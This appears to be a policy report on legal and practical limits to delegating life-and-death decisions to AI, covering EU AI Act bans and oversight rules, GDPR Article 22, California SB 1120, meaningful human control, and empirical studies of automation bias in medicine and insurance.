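- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

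The bans apply to companies that supply AI systems in the EU and to organisations that use them. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), a violation can cost up to €35 million or seven per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

Few of the eight bans are red lines in the strict sense, and none forbids delegating a life-and-death decision. The ban on crime prediction comes closest, because it covers predictions based solely on profiling but lets software support a human assessment based on facts about a crime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows that the ban on real-time identification even has an exception that lets police use the technology to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life.

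The Act puts software that dispatches ambulances or ranks emergency patients in a separate category, high-risk. Suppliers may sell such systems if they meet safety requirements, including human oversight. EU legislators therefore considered some of the clearest civilian life-and-death uses and chose to permit them under these conditions, which are not yet in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

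#### The two bans added in 2026

The same package of amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI that generates realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

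A company breaches these bans if it supplies a system that is intended to produce such material, or one whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaches them only by using a system to produce such material. The legislators stressed that developers may still build the underlying technical capability.

These bans combine the two kinds of red line. The rule for users is purely a use line, while the rule for suppliers also depends on what the system can do, as a behaviour line does. But the safeguards clause makes part of the supplier's duty conditional, so an ordinary image generator stays legal if its filters are good enough. This is probably sensible for a general-purpose tool, because an absolute rule might remove every image generator from the market.

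The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains how the Commission decides whether to add a ban to Article 5. The practice to be banned must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, Article 5 must not already cover it, and other EU laws must leave a gap. The Commission sorted 3,791 AI incidents and hazards reported between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly in the media, and examined about 30 per cent of them in detail. It concluded that sexual deepfakes were a potential gap, because Article 5's bans on manipulation apply to AI that pushes people into harmful behaviour, and these images do not push their victims into such behaviour.

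Other proposals failed this test. Several respondents to a public consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, where the Act treats it as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. One member state suggested a ban on AI intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing law probably covered it.

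This method works for common abuses that leave evidence, but it works poorly for rare disasters. It also makes an early EU ban on automated triage unlikely, because nobody can show that the high-risk rules have failed until those rules apply.

#### Enforcement so far

Article 5 applied for eighteen months before anyone could enforce it under the Act. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act's rules on prohibited practices on 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline for appointing them had passed the previous August.

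No fine under Article 5 is publicly known. The Commission has acted against risks from generative AI under its other digital laws, and Help Net Security mentions a formal investigation the Commission opened in January 2026. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the bans work, but the delay is a warning for a campaign that wants red lines operational within about a year of its launch.

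### The UNESCO Recommendation and California's SB 1120

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Unlike Article 5, the Recommendation directly addresses the delegation of life-and-death decisions: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." It also advises that a person should make the final determination when a decision may be irreversible or involve life and death. Both passages apply outside war, including to hospitals and police forces.

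The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and "should" expresses advice. The Recommendation binds no state or company, and UNESCO cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the text's rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance as a prohibition "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". The adoption claim is accurate, but this description makes the text sound stronger than it is. Governments that run extensive camera surveillance also adopted it, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. The Recommendation is good evidence that the principle sounds acceptable to governments, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a binding version.

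California has a narrower, legally binding rule. Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, governs health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Refusing to cover a cancer drug may be a life-and-death decision, and in such cases the law works as a red line against delegating the decision to software.

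The prohibition covers denial, delay and modification, but not approval, so an insurer has more room to let software approve a claim than refuse one. This is a useful model for other fields because it requires a human decision where a machine's mistake could deprive someone of care, while still allowing software to speed up approvals. It would be hard to apply to allocating the last intensive-care bed, where approving one patient means refusing another.

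SB 1120 applies to health plans and insurers that California regulates. It does not cover the plans of the many employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. Two state agencies supervise the insurers and can penalise them, but no penalty under the AI provisions is widely known. The law requires a qualified person to make the decision but sets no minimum time for that person to spend on a case.

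### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

The *Mapping* study, published in August 2026, covers national law more broadly. Its five authors, one of them from The Future Society, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026 they searched official texts, using AI to help with much of the extraction, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. They recorded the rules they found and also where they had confirmed that no rule existed.

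*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills with some bearing on general-purpose AI. These documents contain 127 prohibitions, including non-binding ones and those in bills that have not yet passed. The paper compares the prohibitions with the seven domains of unacceptable risk from the London workshop.

| Domain | Prohibitions found |
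|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | Common, especially in the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan |
| Human rights and justice | Fifteen: twelve on surveillance, three on AI displacing judges |
| Loss of control | Few, nearly three quarters of them in the United Arab Emirates |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | One |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | None |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | None |
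| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | Outside the study, which excluded defence |

About 54 per cent of the prohibitions fit one of these seven domains, but only 43 per cent fit one of the six on the campaign's list. The difference comes mainly from human rights and justice, which the campaign's list does not include. Eight of the EU's prohibitions on surveillance fit none of the six domains, although they belong to the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study.

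The few rules on loss of control vary widely. Emirati ethics texts reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. The Emirati and Indian texts come close to a rule on life-and-death decisions, but both are non-binding guidance. No two of these rules share a threshold or a trigger, so negotiators could not simply combine them into an international text.

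The international debate is largely about AI capabilities, but 90 of the 127 prohibitions counted concern uses of AI. Another 24 concern capabilities, and 13 concern harmful outcomes. Only a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities are binding, and none of the 127 sets a capability level at which it takes effect.

Most absolute bans also name no way to detect a breach (27 of the 39 that the authors identified). Many conditional bans belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors, while absolute ones often appear in ethics charters or in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing. The authors conclude that national practice offers little basis for a binding international agreement on red lines. This conclusion is more credible because it does not favor a campaign that The Future Society helped to found.

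The finding is less discouraging for a ban on delegating life-and-death decisions to AI, because such a ban could rely on existing regulators of hospitals, insurers and police. But the study is of little use for counting the bans that already exist, because it covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI and leaves out the United States. It therefore excludes SB 1120, and would usually exclude a rule on a program built solely to rank patients.

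## What human control means

An inspector enforcing a ban on delegating life-and-death decisions to AI would have to establish whether a person had controlled a given decision. This is difficult partly because "human control" of AI can mean three things. It can mean control over a particular decision, so that a doctor rather than a program chooses which patient gets the last bed. It can mean control over a system, so that people can correct it or shut it down. Or it can mean political control over a technology, so that a society decides whether anyone builds or uses it.

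A hospital can have one kind of control without the others. If a program assigns beds by itself and the staff can switch it off at any time, the staff control the system, but no person decides who gets a particular bed. A vote in parliament to allow the program would add political control, but the program would still decide each case. In another hospital, doctors might make every decision themselves, with advice from a program that only its supplier can correct.

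Political statements often mix the three kinds of control. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which politicians from eighteen other countries and the president of the European Commission also signed. The call states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Its proposals include mandatory testing before release, which concerns control over systems, and a possible international institution that would convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which concerns political control. None of the proposals would require a person to decide a particular case, so a government could carry them all out and still let its hospitals delegate decisions to software.

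| Demand | What people would control |
|---|---|
| Guterres's statement on life-and-death decisions | Particular decisions |
| UNESCO's advice not to cede such decisions to AI | Particular decisions |
| California's SB 1120, on health insurers | Particular decisions |
| The termination principle in the Universal Guidelines for AI | Systems |
| The Beijing scientists' line against unapproved self-copying | Systems |
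| The Finnish and Norwegian call | Systems, and the technology |
| The Statement on Superintelligence | The technology |
| The Pro-Human AI Declaration's principle on delegation | The technology, including where people use it |

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers often describe a person's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. If nobody can step in before the system acts, humans are out of the loop. A person's place in the loop is easy to check, but knowing it isn't enough to tell whether that person has control.

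An implantable defibrillator in a patient's chest detects a dangerously fast heart rhythm and delivers a shock to correct it. It acts within seconds, often while the patient is unconscious, so no human is in the loop. Yet a cardiologist chose the heart rates at which it acts, reads its records at check-ups and can reprogram it. A doctor who has to approve a program's recommendations on which patients can leave intensive care is in the loop. But if she has forty to approve in an hour and cannot see the reasons for any of them, she has less control than the cardiologist.

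Airliners carry a system that detects another aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, this system told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, but the crew of a cargo plane was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on board both planes. The Russian crew were in the loop and made the final decision, but they did not know that the other plane's system had told its crew to descend. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when a controller contradicts it, which gives them less discretion but makes the two aircraft more likely to move apart.

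### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced it in 2013 to argue that people must control each attack. Diplomats and scholars took it up quickly, partly because the word "meaningful" shifts attention from whether a human is present to how good the control is. But they disagreed about what it required. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against such weapons, argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another scholar, Roorda, thought commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launched a weapon, even if nobody intervened afterwards.

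The most influential attempt at a definition is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They start by noting that a person can be in the loop while "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They then borrow a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help but be unable to go out, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

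Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions from the theory:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

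#### A worked case: admitting pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s medical project that shows how the conditions work. Researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One program predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records had died less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The most accurate program was a neural network, whose reasoning nobody could read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern or others like it.

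Suppose a hospital had used such a program anyway and let it decide whom to admit. An investigator could test for tracking in four steps:

1. Identify the people whose reasons count. Here they are the hospital's doctors and the health authority that sets admission policy.
2. State their reasons. They want to admit any patient whom treatment at home would endanger.
3. Change a relevant fact and see whether the decision changes in the right direction. If a patient also has asthma, a doctor becomes more cautious, but the program becomes more willing to send the patient home.
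4. Change an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week, and check that the decision stays the same.

The program fails at the third step, although its predictions matched the old records well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe similar software that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, which gave good results until it was tested on a husky in the snow.

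The hospital could correct the program or restrict its use. The two philosophers suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The hospital could likewise let the program decide only on patients who have no other lung disease.

To test for tracing, the investigator would ask who understood the program and who felt answerable for it. The developers might know about the asthma pattern but assume that doctors would catch the mistakes. The doctors might know that they answer for their patients but overestimate the program. In that case, nobody would have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between a weapon's programmers and the military commanders who use it, and conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if nobody intends to misuse it.

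The hospital could close the gap by training a senior physician in the program's limits, giving her the authority to restrict or withdraw it, and making clear that she answers for its results. If she then knowingly let it decide on asthmatic patients, a death would trace back to her choice, much as a drunk driver's crash traces back to the decision to drink. Developers would have a duty too, because she can check the program only if they build it to allow checking.

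A decision can meet both conditions and still be bad. If a hospital instructed its program to favour privately insured patients, the program did so reliably, and the managers understood what they had ordered, the program would be under meaningful human control. The two philosophers accept this, and regard control as necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable system.

#### Can anyone measure it?

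Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. They leave open how reliable it has to be, whose reasons count and which reasons are relevant, because they think the answers depend on the setting. This causes little trouble in the pneumonia case, since all doctors agree that asthma calls for caution. But doctors disagree about whether a patient's age should count when two people need the last intensive-care bed, so two inspectors could see the same test outputs from a bed-allocation program and reach opposite verdicts.

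The test also covers only the facts that someone thinks to change. The researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of their programs expressed what it had learned as readable rules. Tracing is even harder to measure, because an examination can show what the physician knows about the program but can hardly show whether she feels responsible for it. The conditions are therefore more useful for designing a system or investigating an accident than as a legal test that a company passes or fails.

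#### Control with nobody present

Once corrected and properly supervised, the pneumonia program could meet both conditions even if it sent home patients whose cases no doctor had considered. The two philosophers intend their account to allow this. They agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance, though they doubt that existing military procedures and training are enough. But anyone who believes that a patient is owed a human decision will object that this kind of control does not provide one.

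The difference would matter in a treaty, since several of the campaign's example red lines depend on the phrase "meaningful human control". If negotiators adopted the Delft definition, hospitals could delegate life-and-death decisions to a system that tracked the right reasons and that someone understood. A rule that a person must always decide would forbid this.

Negotiators could instead follow Asaro and require a human decision shortly before each outcome. In civilian life, this rule would forbid implantable defibrillators, which save lives because nobody has to approve the shock. It would also permit a doctor to approve forty decisions an hour, unless it specified how much time and information she must have. A workable prohibition on delegation would need an exemption for devices like the defibrillator and a minimum standard for the human decision, and the phrase "meaningful human control"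 provides neither.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law contains separate rules on control over systems and control over decisions. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, is mainly about systems. It applies to high-risk AI, such as ambulance-dispatch software. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

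- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a safe state

The last requirement is more careful than the campaign's termination principle, which demands immediate shutdown without mentioning a safe state.

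Overseers must have these abilities, but Article 14 does not generally oblige them to decide anything. A program could dispatch every ambulance in a city by itself while one person watched and could override it. The article requires a human decision in each case only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check if it considers the check disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their freedom.

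The article also sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that oversight is required in addition to the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity, and is meant in particular for risks that remain despite them.

The 2025 paper also lists knowing when not to use an output as one of the overseer's tasks. An inspector can easily check that a control room has a stop button and that its staff hold training certificates. But to learn whether the staff would catch a dangerous error, the inspector would have to watch them work on outputs that include some faulty ones.

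None of this applies yet, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. In the amending regulation, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the amendments clarify a grace period for older systems. Broadly, a system already on the market when the rules start need not meet them until its design changes significantly.

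Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern aircraft or cars, including self-driving cars. These come under their own safety laws, which are to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". For medical devices, the Commission can limit individual requirements of the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give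 their view and contest the decision.

An organisation could seemingly get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. It outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

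In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a low score. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work between them. The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from the scoring company, and the bank generally could not give one. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

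Under this reasoning, a hospital's risk score could count as the decision itself if doctors almost always followed it, whoever signed the form. DataGuidance reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a similar conclusion about AI in general, where a program's suggestions play a significant role in a decision. But the judgment involved a scoring company and a lender that were separate organisations, and it is less clear that the same reasoning applies when a hospital's own doctors use its own program. The judges also did not say how often people must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". If doctors agree with a program 95 per cent of the time, they may be deferring to it, or the program may simply be right. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority to change the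 decision, but their guidance sets no numerical test either.

Under Article 22, a fully automated decision based on health data needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, and Article 22 does not include the exception, found elsewhere in the GDPR, for processing personal data to protect someone's life. Read literally, it therefore forbids a hospital to leave the triage of unconscious patients entirely to software unless a law authorises this. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a ban on delegating life-and-death decisions in medicine, although a legislature can lift it. The right to human intervention protects patients much less than it protects people in credit disputes, because a patient whom the software ranked too low may die before anyone reviews the case.

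Article 22 may change. In March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected to a Commission proposal that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states had dropped this change in an early compromise text. The member states agreed on their joint position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament.

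## How well human oversight works in practice

A rule that a person must make the final decision assumes that the person will correct some of the machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they seldom cite evidence for this assumption. Some restrict only "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to override the software. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the software and consider all the relevant information. Green concluded from the research then available that people could not reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

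Reviewers can even make results worse, because they sometimes overturn correct outputs. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions about patients and gets 50 of them wrong. A doctor reviews them all and corrects half of the mistakes, which rescues 25 decisions. But she also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which spoils 38. The hospital ends up with 13 more wrong decisions than if nobody had reviewed anything. In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

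*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

As a program improves, *e* shrinks, and a reviewer must leave almost all of the correct outputs unchanged to be useful. But the formula counts every mistake equally, whereas a hospital might accept 38 unnecessary admissions to prevent 25 deaths.

Human oversight often makes decisions worse in American courts, where many judges see a program's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

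### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of the assumption. This meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

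When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Both effects appeared in one set of experiments in the analysis, which used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People sorting photographs of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, which was less than the AI scored by itself. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

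Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human checks. The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so they do not show that the shortfall against the better of the two has grown.

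Doctors fit this pattern too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

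A more recent experiment found a larger benefit. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and let them change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But CORA's answers were right for about 87 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, so the physicians were probably still less accurate than CORA.

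For life-and-death decisions, these results support letting people use AI rather than banning it altogether. They also suggest that requiring a human decision will often reduce accuracy once the software is better than the people reviewing it, which is when hospitals have the most reason to delegate decisions to it.

#### An exception in child protection

Human judgement seemed to add something in a trial at an American child protection agency. Its social workers decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a wrong decision can leave a child in mortal danger. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which had a sample of 4,681 and let teams consult an algorithm for some families but not others. The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. Teams looked at the score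 in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available, and were free to ignore it.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams' notes suggest that the score spared them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed at home. The teams did not simply follow the score; they also had information the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the latest allegation, and could ask whether an investigation would help.

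Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. But the trial is strong evidence that human oversight can be more than a formality, especially as it measured harm to real children rather than test scores.

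### Automation bias

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the experimenters had chosen them. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

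| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | AI error rate above which their review would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column applies the formula above to the experiment's figures. Even the most experienced radiologists would have improved on the suggestions only if more than about a quarter of them were wrong. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate for real clinics, because the radiologists chose among several grades of suspicion and some ratings counted as wrong may have been near misses. The experiment also had no round without suggestions, so its results cannot separate the harm done by bad suggestions from the help given by good ones.

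Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, filled both gaps by using a commercial AI product and having readers work without it first. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI.

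By contrast, on 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21 to 39 per cent. The software attached a score to each mark, so perhaps a low score reassured readers who would otherwise have called the woman back. According to eye-tracking data in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when they examined cancers the AI had not marked, which suggests that they searched less. The difference was small, though (0.44 against 0.47).

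*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms misled inexperienced readers of brain scans. They rated 63 per cent of one set of scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23 per cent when AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Together, these small studies hint that experience protects doctors better against false alarms than against false reassurance. That would be worrying for triage, where the fatal mistake is usually to treat a sick patient as safe.

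Training does not remove the problem. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those with an error-free version.

### Information, time and skill

Automation bias is partly a sensible response to the reviewer's position. An organisation usually buys software because it outperforms staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes. If they have only the information the software used, they have little basis for disagreeing with it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as it gets harder to check an output independently. Green describes London police officers who watched a live facial recognition system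 and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The social workers in the American trial were better placed because they had information of their own.

Reviewers also need time to use such information. The doctor in the earlier example has forty discharges to approve in an hour, or ninety seconds for each. She could use that time to read the program's summary or examine the patient's record, but probably not both. AI can also add to the work. In the British mammography study, readers' median time per case rose from 25 seconds when the software marked nothing to 34 seconds when it made four or more marks.

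Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skill people need to review its output. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations studied from the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

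A drop of six percentage points within three months is large, but it may not be due to lost skill alone. The study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for those differences but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

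A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that chance could explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI, but did not clearly keep the gain afterwards.

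Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a hospital that uses AI every day and relies on its doctors to notice when it fails. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and neither study tested whether doctors get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The evidence for deskilling is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

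### Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two disputes over American health insurance suggest that some human review may be nominal. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it. The system passed mismatches to company doctors to reject. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

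Cigna called the report misleading. It said that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, that the software sped up payment for routine tests, and that most of these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. If that is right, few of these rejections were life-and-death decisions, although a patient who expects a large bill may avoid the next test. Members sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. There is no widely known final judgment on whether the doctors' review was adequate.

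The UnitedHealth case is closer to a life-and-death decision. Families of two deceased patients sued the company in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people. According to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and that patients who appealed against the resulting denials of coverage won more than nine times in ten. Even if true, that figure would not be the program's overall error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases.

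The news site STAT found a more specific sign of nominal review in internal documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. Staff with such a target could formally disagree with the algorithm but would have good reason not to. The company denies that the algorithm decides anything. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum called the algorithm a guide to the care a patient may need and said coverage decisions are based on federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

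No court has yet decided who is right. A judge dismissed several claims in 2025 but let those for breach of contract proceed. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal documents (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court later gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they could sue on behalf of all affected patients. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

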